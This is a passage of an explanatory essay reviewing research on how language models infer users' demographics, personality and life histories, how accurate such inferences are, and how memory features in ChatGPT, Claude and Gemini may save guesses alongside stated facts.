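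### When the user has already said who they are

Stating an identity reduced misclassification but did not eliminate it. When users who had introduced themselves as women asked Llama about stereotypically male topics, the probe classified them as men 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for neutral topics. For Gemma, the probe classified self-described white users with Asian interests as Asian 68 percent of the time.

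Llama's answers were much better than its probe readings suggest. When the women in the same conversations asked Llama what their gender was, it answered correctly 97.6 percent of the time. Its answers to indirect questions used exclusively male terms in 6.1 percent of cases, up from 3.2 percent with neutral topics.

Gemma's answers changed more. For non-binary users with stereotypically male interests, the share of indirect answers that used only male terms rose from about 3 to 23 percent. Gemma also became worse at repeating what users had told it. When users who had said they were Black asked for their race, Gemma correctly told about 72 percent of them after neutral topics, but only 26 percent after Asian topics. It never gave a wrong race in these cases, so the remaining answers left the user's race out.

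### Do the probe readings mean anything?

The neutral conversations give us reason to be suspicious of the probes. Users in these conversations talked about things like bread, water and watching films. By the end, the probe for Gemma classified essentially all of them as children, and the probe for Llama did so about 90 percent of the time. Yet only 0.2 percent of Gemma's answers to the indirect questions about age named children and no other age group.

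Holmov and colleagues tested their own version of this method on three models. In all three, probes trained on explicit statements did little better than guessing on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations transferred much better, scoring between 0.58 and 0.72 out of 1 on explicit statements, compared with about 0.7 on ordinary conversations.

This is a serious but not decisive objection to the jump from 7.4 to 98.8 percent. Holmov and colleagues scored the probes against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, not the user's true traits. The probes trained on ordinary conversations had an advantage because they had learned from the same kind of answers. Their 13 attributes also include neither race nor age, so nobody has repeated the test on a probe for "Asian". The templated conversations about soup are unlike both the explicit statements and ordinary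 chats, so we can't tell how badly the original probes did on them.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested the models without a probe, by inserting the words "I think the race of this user is" and checking which group was the most probable next word. For Gemma, "Asian" came first in 0.8 percent of neutral conversations and 98.4 percent of those with Asian topics, which agrees with the probe. For Llama, it came first in only 0.8 percent of the conversations with Asian topics, even though a quarter of Llama's indirect answers named Asian people.

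The models' answers are the safest evidence because they don't depend on interpreting the activations. Stereotyped topics made Llama far more likely to write as if the user were Asian or Hispanic. They also raised the share of Gemma's indirect answers that used only female terms from about 20 to 40 percent. But these are small models, and real users seldom mention six stereotyped interests in a row.

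### Who gets to be the struggling student?

A life story needs events as well as an identity. Much less research covers the events models invent for their users than the events they invent for fictional characters, but the fiction at least shows which plots models readily produce.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, and each model answered every prompt 1,000 times. No prompt mentions race or gender. In half of them, one character is in a stronger position than the other, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The models chose the characters' names, and the researchers estimated race from the first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters.

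When the prompts gave neither character more power, between 71 and 84 percent of the characters were white, depending on the model and setting. Other groups appeared far more often when a story included someone in a weaker position, such as a struggling student with a mentor at school.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
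| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |

Roughly 18 percent of the 75,000 such stories had a struggling Maria. Amari, a name mostly given to Black people, was an exception, with 1,251 star students and 2 struggling ones. Nearly all the exceptions came from one model, Google's PaLM 2.

Shieh and colleagues also report that some groups are hundreds or thousands of times more likely to appear in the weaker role than in the stronger one. The raw counts are striking on their own, but the largest of these ratios depend on very small numbers. Juan's ratio of 184, for example, would have been much lower with a few more star students called Juan.

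The models also gave reasons for the characters' struggles. In a story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language. John tutors her until she excels. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who has trouble with English, and a patient American called Charlie helps him raise his grades. In another Claude story, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job, and a social worker called Sara finds food for his family. All three stories end happily, and the first two trace the character's difficulty to their background.

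In these stories, the prompt supplied the struggle, and the model generated the character who had it and the reason for it. A user who asks for help with a failing grade also supplies a struggle. Because the stories are about invented characters, they can't establish that the model fills in a matching background for a user, though that is a reasonable concern.

People write stereotyped stories too, and a model trained on their writing could be repeating them. But an earlier comparison suggests that models can stereotype more than people do. *Marked Personas* (2023) found more racial stereotypes in descriptions of people by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in descriptions that humans wrote from the same prompts.

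### Newer models, similar plots

The models in the Shieh study are now very old. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 more recent ones, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, in ten languages. Most of the team works at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. They gave each model one fact about the main character, such as being poor, and a situation, such as a job interview, and the model made up the rest. Other language models then extracted the character's profile on 19 attributes from each of about 650,000 stories.

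To find out which details go together, the team computed

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

where a is the fact in the prompt and b is a detail the model added. Suppose that 4 percent of all characters were disabled, but 10 percent of poor characters were. The lift from "poor" to "disabled" would be 2.5. The researchers kept an association if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2. An association can pass this test even though most of the characters don't fit it, as in this example.

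The team found 1,580 associations. Many are common sense, such as older characters being retired, and these are closer to inference than invention. The team then asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforce a harmful stereotype. By their ratings, about 15 percent did, and every model produced at least 20 of these. The link from poor to disabled appeared in all ten languages. Ten models made rich characters Jewish unusually often. In English, the models tended to make Latin American immigrants less educated.

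Le Jeune and colleagues found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests a common source such as similar training data. More capable models did no better. Claude Opus scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, so a model can do well on such a test and still write stereotypes into its stories.

A character's age also changes the plot. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B about everyday matters like online banking and making friends. Younger characters explored opportunities and formed new relationships, while older ones dealt with loss, kept to familiar routines and got help from younger people, who sometimes made decisions for them. Even the cheerful stories often presented an older person's success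 as surprising.

The prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", which could mean an older reader or an older character. If some models wrote for an older reader, the result is arguably more relevant to chatbots, because those models were choosing a plot to suit that reader.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using prompts that differed in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Changing that one word was enough to shift the stories' values, with stories for sons emphasizing agency (independence and achievement) more and communion (warmth and connection with others) less.

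Without any such word, the models fall back on defaults, which aren't always the same. In Sojib and colleagues' stories about "a person", the main character was usually a younger adult and hardly ever middle-aged. Several writers interviewed for *Fabula* (2026) found that models made characters white, and sometimes middle class, when the writers had deliberately left these details open. One writer kept getting a white man in his forties. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) also found that models favoured male characters when the prompt gave no attributes, and that naming an attribute reduced the preference. But Choi and colleagues' story prompt nearly always produced a woman. The default race seems fairly consistent, but the default gender depends on the request.

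The plots also follow a default pattern. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers describe generating 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, nearly all for a named nationality. They report that the stories were culturally stereotyped and similar to one another.

### Complete lives on demand

Some researchers hope to replace survey respondents with people whose whole lives are invented by models. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes a method called Anthology, which gives a model an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" and lets it write a first-person life story, or backstory. The story may mention a home town, an age and money troubles, and its style can suggest the narrator's values.

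Kang uses base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. He argues that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it reproduce much less of the variety in how people talk and behave. If so, a chatbot that fills in missing facts about a user's life may produce a narrower range of lives than its base model could.

The next step is to match the invented people to real respondents. For each backstory j, the model gives a probability for every demographic trait the narrator might have. The match with a real person i gets the weight

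w(i, j) = P(d_j1 = t_i1) × P(d_j2 = t_i2) × … × P(d_jk = t_ik)

where t_i1 to t_ik are the real person's traits and d_j1 to d_jk are the narrator's. Take a respondent who is a woman in her thirties with a degree. If a backstory gives 0.9 for woman, 0.5 for thirties and 0.8 for a degree, the weight is 0.36. One version of the method gives each respondent the backstory with the highest weight, and another finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The model then reads the backstory and answers the survey questions in character.

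For longer backstories, the method interviews a base model over several turns and uses a second, chat-trained model to reject poor answers. This makes the backstories more detailed and consistent, so a narrator who was an only child in one answer is less likely to have a sister in the next. But the second model has no information about the matched respondent's life, so it can check the story only for internal consistency.

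With these backstories, the models came closer to the spread of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys than with earlier ways of describing a persona. That is useful for studying a population, but it doesn't require the stories to be right about any particular person. Suppose 60 percent of respondents support a policy, and so do 60 percent of the invented people paired with them. If the pairing carries no information about opinions on this policy, a respondent and their invented counterpart will agree only 52 percent of the time.

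## How accurate are these accounts of a user's traits, past and future?

Invented people can, as a group, match the opinions of a population without matching any one person in it. Researchers can find out how often a model is right about an individual only if they have something that person wrote and a reliable record of who they are. Most studies with both cover present traits, such as age or gender.

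### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user. The first guess of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was right 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (98 percent) and place of birth (93), and worse on age (78), occupation (72), education (68) and income (63). In one example, a commenter complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

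Some users had stated the answer in their comments. After a commercial anonymisation tool deleted details such as place names and ages, GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest cases fell from 85 to 44 percent. Its accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent, so it was still inferring many locations from subtler hints such as local slang.

The users never confirmed these answers; the researchers inferred the correct ones themselves by reading each profile, using forum names and, for harder cases, a search engine. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers also scored only the 1,066 answers they were at least "quite certain" of. About three quarters of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 users) went unscored, presumably in many cases because the comments revealed too little. A chatbot that filled in the whole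 profile would have to guess at those too, and could do far worse on them.

### Why rare traits are hard to infer

The dating-site essays in *Language Models Model Us* came with the writers' own answers, which makes them a better check. GPT-3.5 did well on gender but was right about sexuality only 67 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for answering "straight" for everybody. Since at most 7 percent of the writers were not straight, at least 26 percent of them must have been straight people whom the model labelled gay or bisexual.

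The model gave too little weight to the base rate, meaning how common a trait is before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(trait | cue) = P(cue | trait) × P(trait) / P(cue)

A model that infers a trait from a cue can be wrong most of the time, even if the cue is six times as common among people with the trait. Suppose that 5 percent of users have a trait, and that 60 percent of those users mention a certain cue, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 30 of the 50 with the trait would mention the cue, and so would 95 of the 950 without it. Only 30 of those 125 people, or 24 percent, have the trait, so a model that relied on the cue would be wrong roughly three times out of four.

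A second independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 65 percent, and a third to 92 percent. But real cues overlap. Someone who mentions sleeping badly will probably mention being tired too, so the second cue adds less evidence than an independent one would.

This is a particular problem for mental health, because many specific conditions are uncommon but their signs are common. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in 240 synthetic conversations, a model's first guess was right for 74.6 percent of mental-health attributes and 80.4 percent of demographic and socioeconomic ones. The demographic facts were easier partly because the simulated users tended to state them outright. These figures don't show how often a model would infer a condition in a healthy user. That rate was 10 percent in the example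 above, and for a rare condition it matters more than anything else. If it were 1 percent, the same cue would give a 76 percent probability of the condition.

### What real chat histories reveal

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated such facts about themselves, then had Llama-3.3-70B infer those facts from the remaining messages. The table shows overall accuracy, calculated from their results for each group.

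| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age (four brackets) | 52% | 40% |

The model guessed users' countries impressively well, although Brazil was easier to guess because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. Its guesses about gender were only ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing "man". It recognised 89 percent of the men and half of the women.

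The model predicted age only slightly better than a conventional classifier that used measurable features of the messages. The model scored 0.51 on weighted F1 and the classifier scored 0.48. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a label is right when it is given with the share of people it applies to who receive it. The model did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

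Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of the short rationales the model wrote for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions. The model took technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. A written rationale may not be what caused a guess, but the model's errors fit these assumptions. It failed to identify almost half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain, and it underestimated the age of people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software.

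Errors like these don't average out over a longer conversation. If a model treats questions about Linux as a sign that the user is male, each one a woman asks makes it more likely to misidentify her as male.

Correct guesses about country and gender typically settled within the first 5 percent of a donor's history, the smallest portion the researchers tested. Donors had written about a thousand messages each on average, so 5 percent is about 50 messages for an average donor. On the much shorter PRISM conversations, even a decoder that read the model's activations matched users' gender only 61 percent of the time.

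Zaman and Garimella tested other attributes on 212 of the Indian users. The model's F1 scores were 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common each answer was. For example, the model scored 0.88 on gender in this group, but 174 of the 212 users were men, so calling everyone a man would have scored 0.74.

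A chatbot often doesn't need to guess what a user does for a living. About a third of the messages in the original histories contained personal information, and a quarter of those concerned work or education. Users probably told the chatbot much of what it gets right about them.

### Made-up users are easier to read

Many tests of personalization use synthetic conversations, in which a language model plays a user with assigned traits. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting probe scores, shows how obvious those traits can be in the text. It applies a simple classifier, without access to the model's activations, to the role-played chats on which Chen and colleagues trained their probes. The classifier scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status, about as well as the probes did. It scored nearly as high using only the simulated users'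 messages.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared synthetic and real conversations. Its dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 real users. For the comparison, Llama-3.3-70B listed stable facts about 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones. Three annotators then judged whether each fact was valid, making 5,949 judgments in all. They found an additional 22 percent of the facts problematic when the conversations were real.

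GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. In 54 percent, the model had overgeneralized, for example by inferring from one translation request that a user "is learning French." In 20 percent, the visible part of the conversation didn't support the claim. In another 16 percent, the model had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user. When one user asked for help with a cover letter for a fictional applicant, the model attributed five years of marketing experience to the user.

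The annotators didn't know the users, so they could judge whether a conversation supported a claim about a user, but not whether the claim was true. The person who wanted the French translation may have been learning French after all. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. And the dataset treats everyone behind one internet address as the same user, which could mix up members of a household. These problems make the 22 percent figure rough, but the types of error are still informative, because overgeneralization is how a chatbot gets from a single remark to a claim about someone's life.

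### Personality

A life story also describes a person's character. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. Three language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, read the transcripts and estimated each person's scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use.

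The best correlation between a model's estimates and people's own scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. At that level, the estimates account for about 6 percent of the differences between people (0.25 squared). No model got above 0.15 on any other trait. When GPT-4o mini saw only about 100 tokens of each interview, most correlations fell below 0.06.

Measurement error can hardly explain correlations this close to zero. A questionnaire with two items per trait is crude, and people can be wrong about themselves, so even a perfect judge of character would fall short of a correlation of 1. But these correlations are also far below the 0.75 in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, where models had written the interviews to fit a personality profile.

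The estimates were very stable, however. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same interviews through GPT-4o mini three times, reliability across the runs was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five traits. A model can repeat the same mistake consistently, so someone who asks a chatbot about their personality twice and gets the same answer may wrongly take this as confirmation.

Classifiers trained for the task do somewhat better. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort people into three levels on each trait. The model beat chance in multiple cases. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44 percent higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, the model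 was right about 48 percent of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews article about this research, gives the accuracy as up to 60 percent, which means the model was wrong about at least two in five people.

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models will probably detect more, but none can recover what a person's words don't reveal.

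### Every added detail can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot's story about a user contains five independent details and each is 80 percent likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If each detail in a life story has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, a story with ten details has an 11 percent chance of being entirely true. The details in a real story are not independent, since one misreading can produce several errors. For a story with five details, the chance that all are true could be as high as 80 percent, if the details are always either all true or all false, or as low as zero, if every story contains exactly one error. In both cases, one detail in five is wrong on average.

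An accuracy of 80 percent is also optimistic. Llama was roughly that accurate at inferring a user's country from a complete chat history, and much less accurate at inferring age.

Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing. "You are burned out" is a bare claim, but "you are burned out because your parents taught you to push through everything" sounds like an explanation. The second statement can't be more probable than the first, because it is true only if the first is also true. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed statement more probable the conjunction fallacy.

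### Past events and their causes

Language models capture a lot about how lives usually go. For *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. Each history was a dated list of events such as finishing school, marrying, changing jobs or receiving a diagnosis. When the researchers inserted one event from elsewhere into someone's history, the model picked it out 93.9 percent of the time. When they shuffled the events and removed the dates, the model put most of them back in order.

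In another test, the model received a person's history up to age 25 and a single event from around age 65, and had to fill in the four decades between. This is close to what a chatbot does when it makes up a past for its user. The average overlap between the generated and real types of event was 0.59, where 1 means that the two sets are identical. That is fairly good, but there were only 20 types of event, and several of them, such as marriage and retirement, happen in most lives. The model also started with 25 years of verified history. A chatbot that has read three sentences has much less evidence of what happened in someone's childhood, even if its account is equally plausible.

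None of these results concerns causes, which are harder to check than events. Suppose that 30 percent of students with strict parents burn out, compared with 20 percent of other students, and that strict parenting causes the whole difference and never prevents burnout. Out of 100 students with strict parents, 30 burn out, but 20 of those would have burned out anyway. A chatbot that told all 30 that their upbringing was to blame would be right about 10 of them. The students' present circumstances may not distinguish those 10 from the other 20, so even a chatbot that knew for certain about the parents and the burnout would usually be wrong to blame one for the other.

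Researchers can estimate the average effect of an upbringing by comparing large groups of people, and a model can learn such averages from its training data. But a few messages from one student don't show how that student's life would have gone with a different upbringing.

### Predicting what happens next

The evidence on forecasts is extensive and rather discouraging. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and "grit" and whether the family had been evicted. The teams received data from birth to age nine from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000 and their families. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark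 model.

Researchers usually score such predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is what happened to a person, ŷ is the prediction for them, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for grit. An R² of 0.2 is less useful than it sounds, because it reduces the typical error by only about 11 percent compared with predicting the average for everyone.

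A high accuracy score can hide a failure like this. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying…* gives the eviction rate in the challenge's training data as 6 percent. At that rate, a forecaster who predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right 94 percent of the time but would miss every eviction.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers had just happened to choose six difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, they trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes unsurprisingly included the child's height and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological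 parent. The complicated models also had little advantage over a regression with a single variable, with a median gain in R² of 0.01.

In these results, outcomes that concerned only the teenager were less predictable than those that concerned only a parent, with median scores of 0.02 and 0.11. Broad measures, which combine many questions, were more predictable than single facts, at 0.06 compared with 0.02. A forecast that a teenager will have a hard time is therefore a little more reliable than a forecast about a particular job or relationship, but both are unreliable.

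To understand why life outcomes are hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study in depth. The families' stories suggested sources of unpredictability that may apply broadly. Part of the difficulty is that some events happen after the data end. For example, a record that ends at age nine can't include a teacher taking an interest in the child at 12, or a parent later falling ill.

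Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and leave open whether newer methods would do better. Liu and colleagues' language model provides some evidence that they would. Given part of someone's history, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for XGBoost, a widely used conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for XGBoost, so it was far better at timing but only slightly better at predicting what would happen. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when a lot happens. Many students who leave a course are that age.

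The best evidence that a short text can predict someone's future comes from Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than…*. In 1969, thousands of British 11-year-olds wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers, added measures of vocabulary, grammar and sentiment, and trained statistical models on this data. The essays predicted how much education the writers would have by age 33 (R² = 0.26) nearly as well as their teachers' assessments did (0.29) and better than their parents' education did (0.12). Combining the essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data raised the R² to 0.38.

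This is a remarkable result for 250 words, and Wolfram presents it as evidence against the claim that lives are essentially unpredictable. But an essay is a direct sample of a child's writing ability, which is clearly relevant to how far they will get in school. The essays contained much less information about the inner life that a chatbot's story tends to describe, with an R² of 0.03 for anxious and withdrawn behaviour and 0.08 for motivation at school.

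Models also predict personality better when they are trained on known outcomes. Wolfram's models learned from thousands of essays that children wrote on the same topic, along with records of their later lives. The essays accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in agreeableness and openness at age 50. Zhu and colleagues' models did worse, even though their interviews were recorded on the same day as the questionnaire. A short text may therefore contain more information about someone's personality than a chatbot can extract without such training. A chatbot advising a student has no records of what happened to people who sent it similar messages, and it never gets feedback on whether its forecast came true.

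### Why a wrong description can feel right

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, a 1949 paper by the psychologist Bertram Forer, casts doubt on users' own judgments that a chatbot has described them accurately, even if they know themselves better than any researcher does. In a classroom experiment, Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a written sketch of their character, supposedly based on the results. The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26. Forer had given all of them the same sketch, which he had put together largely from a newsstand astrology book.

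People's readiness to accept vague, widely applicable descriptions of themselves as accurate is now called the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. One of Forer's statements, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," is true of most people, so his students weren't necessarily wrong to think the sketch described them. Their mistake was to treat it as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular.

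In terms of Bayes' rule, a statement that fits nearly everyone can be very likely to be true without giving any information about how a user differs from others. Using such statements also changes the result of the calculation with five details. If a chatbot chooses five details that are each true of 95 percent of people, all five will be true of about 77 percent of its users, assuming independence. The story will be mostly accurate, even though the chatbot could have written it without reading the user's messages.

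Forer's experiment didn't involve chatbots, but a chatbot can also make a general description seem specific by including the user's own words. Its errors may be flattering too, and few people will object to hearing that they are kind and hard-working. In Zhu and colleagues' study, only about 100 of roughly 500 interviewees rated themselves highly on agreeableness or conscientiousness, but the models put up to nearly 300 more in the "high" group.

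The sketches that Cheng and colleagues collected from GPT-4o averaged 4.3 out of 5, almost the same as Forer's. Cheng's raters were judging strangers, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a high rating alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A better test would give each user two unlabelled descriptions, one based on their own chats and one based on somebody else's. If users rated both about equally, the Barnum effect would explain why the descriptions seemed accurate to them. If they reliably preferred their own, the chatbot would have picked up something about them, although they might just be recognising topics they had discussed.

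### What a few messages can support

The student who is leaving a course has written three sentences. From these, a chatbot can learn the facts the student stated and infer a few others without a theory of the student's character, such as that the student is troubled by the conversation with their parents. It could also guess that the student is under 30, and would probably be right, mostly because students tend to be young. A single unusual clue can support a more specific guess, as with the hook turn in Melbourne, but the student has given none.

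Hesitating for three weeks is weak evidence of a diagnosis such as depression, because it is common among people who aren't depressed. The student's three sentences contain even less text than the 100 tokens from which GPT-4o mini could infer almost nothing about personality.

Longer conversations would make some of these guesses more accurate. After fifty messages, the chatbot might have a good idea of the student's country and a fair idea of their gender, and the student might have mentioned burnout outright. More messages would do much less to support the claim that strict parents caused the burnout, unless the student had a good reason to think so, and even then the chatbot would only be repeating the student's theory. On whether the student will have recovered in a year, a chatbot can honestly say only how people in similar situations tend to fare, if it has reliable figures.

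## What does persistent memory add to the story?

Persistent memory lets a chatbot use details from one conversation with the student in another months later, instead of starting each chat from nothing. This can make a life story more accurate, because the chatbot has less to guess if the student has already described their parents. But the chatbot can also save its guesses, with nothing to distinguish them from saved facts.

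### From saved notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* explains that the model wrote these notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In later chats, the model received the notes along with the user's new message.

In April 2025, OpenAI also gave the model access to past chats, through the first version of a background process it calls dreaming. This supplemented the notes but wasn't good enough to replace them. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version, Dreaming V3, which draws on many conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. The general term for condensing past chats this way is memory synthesis. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that free accounts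 would get dreaming for the first time.

OpenAI's main argument for the change is that notes become outdated. In one of its examples, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for takeaway that is still open, and the chatbot recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. Notes can also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an OpenAI FAQ that gives "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" as an example.

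Those two notes don't contradict each other, since runners often sprain their ankles. But a summary that covers both has to relate them somehow, perhaps as "was training for a marathon until they sprained an ankle". This adds a sequence and a cause that neither note contains. The user may have sprained the ankle years before taking up running, or may still be training. Synthesis therefore brings memory closer to a life story than a list of notes does, and it creates new opportunities to invent something.

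It is unclear how close ChatGPT's memory summary comes to a life story in practice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the summary sorts information into categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education, and OpenAI's own sample covers similar topics. That is more like a profile than a biography, and OpenAI has not published an example in which the summary explains someone's present by their childhood.

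Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. This is the main complaint in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalized answer, such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too. Under the old system, a user who found "has strict parents" among the notes could delete it. Now the same assumption might affect an answer without appearing in the summary.

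### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals. ChatGPT should carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. For example, it should remember which camera someone owns, suggest vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and stop treating a birthday party as upcoming once the date has passed.

According to Glasp, scores on OpenAI's test of factual recall rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 notes to 82.8 percent with Dreaming V3. This gain should reduce the need for guessing, but a system can recall every stated fact and still add false ones. If two versions of ChatGPT both remember a user's camera, but one also wrongly infers that the user took up photography to cope with a divorce, both would still get full marks on a question about camera accessories.

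None of the evaluations OpenAI describes penalises unsupported inferences. The test of staying current comes closest, because it catches outdated statements. OpenAI does list correctness among the problems it wanted to solve, and it may have other, unpublished tests.

One of the post's examples shows why such a test would be useful. A user is planning a trip to Singapore, and OpenAI lists what ChatGPT has learned from earlier travel planning: the user enjoys wildlife photography, prefers hotels with strong air conditioning, and likes a quiet dinner more than a crowded bar. The sample answer also advises against hawker centres (open-air food courts) because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating", which isn't on that list. The user may have said so in another chat, or the model may have extrapolated it from the remark about crowded bars, and a reader of the example can't tell which.

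### How Claude and Gemini build memory

Anthropic has moved in almost the opposite direction. Claude's older memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during a chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says that correcting one of these short files fixes the mistake in every later conversation.

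By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. This should keep many diagnoses out of its memory, but it excludes information by subject, regardless of the evidence for it. "User is burned out" might be blocked as health information even if the student had said it. "User has strict parents" might get through, because Anthropic lists the people in a user's life as part of the everyday context Claude remembers.

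Google's Gemini also draws on past chats. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google uses them to generate "personalised insights", which may involve sensitive information the user has provided. Google turned the feature on by default when it introduced it (*Use past chats to get more personalized responses*).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How memory forms | A background process updates a summary of past chats | The model saves separate topics during chats | Google generates "personalised insights" from past chats |
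| What users can read | A summary that may omit details | Every saved topic, according to Anthropic | An editable summary |
| Sensitive subjects | Can appear if the user mentions them | Left out unless the user opts in | Gemini may use them if the user mentions them |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Saved topics remain | Gemini stops using that chat |

Users can also connect Gemini to their email, photos and other Google services through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists several mistakes the model may make. It may infer that someone loves heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets that were a present for their brother. It may also mistake a mother for a grandmother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds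 that the model may assume a parent likes golf because they have hundreds of photos taken at golf courses, when they don't like golf and go because their son plays.

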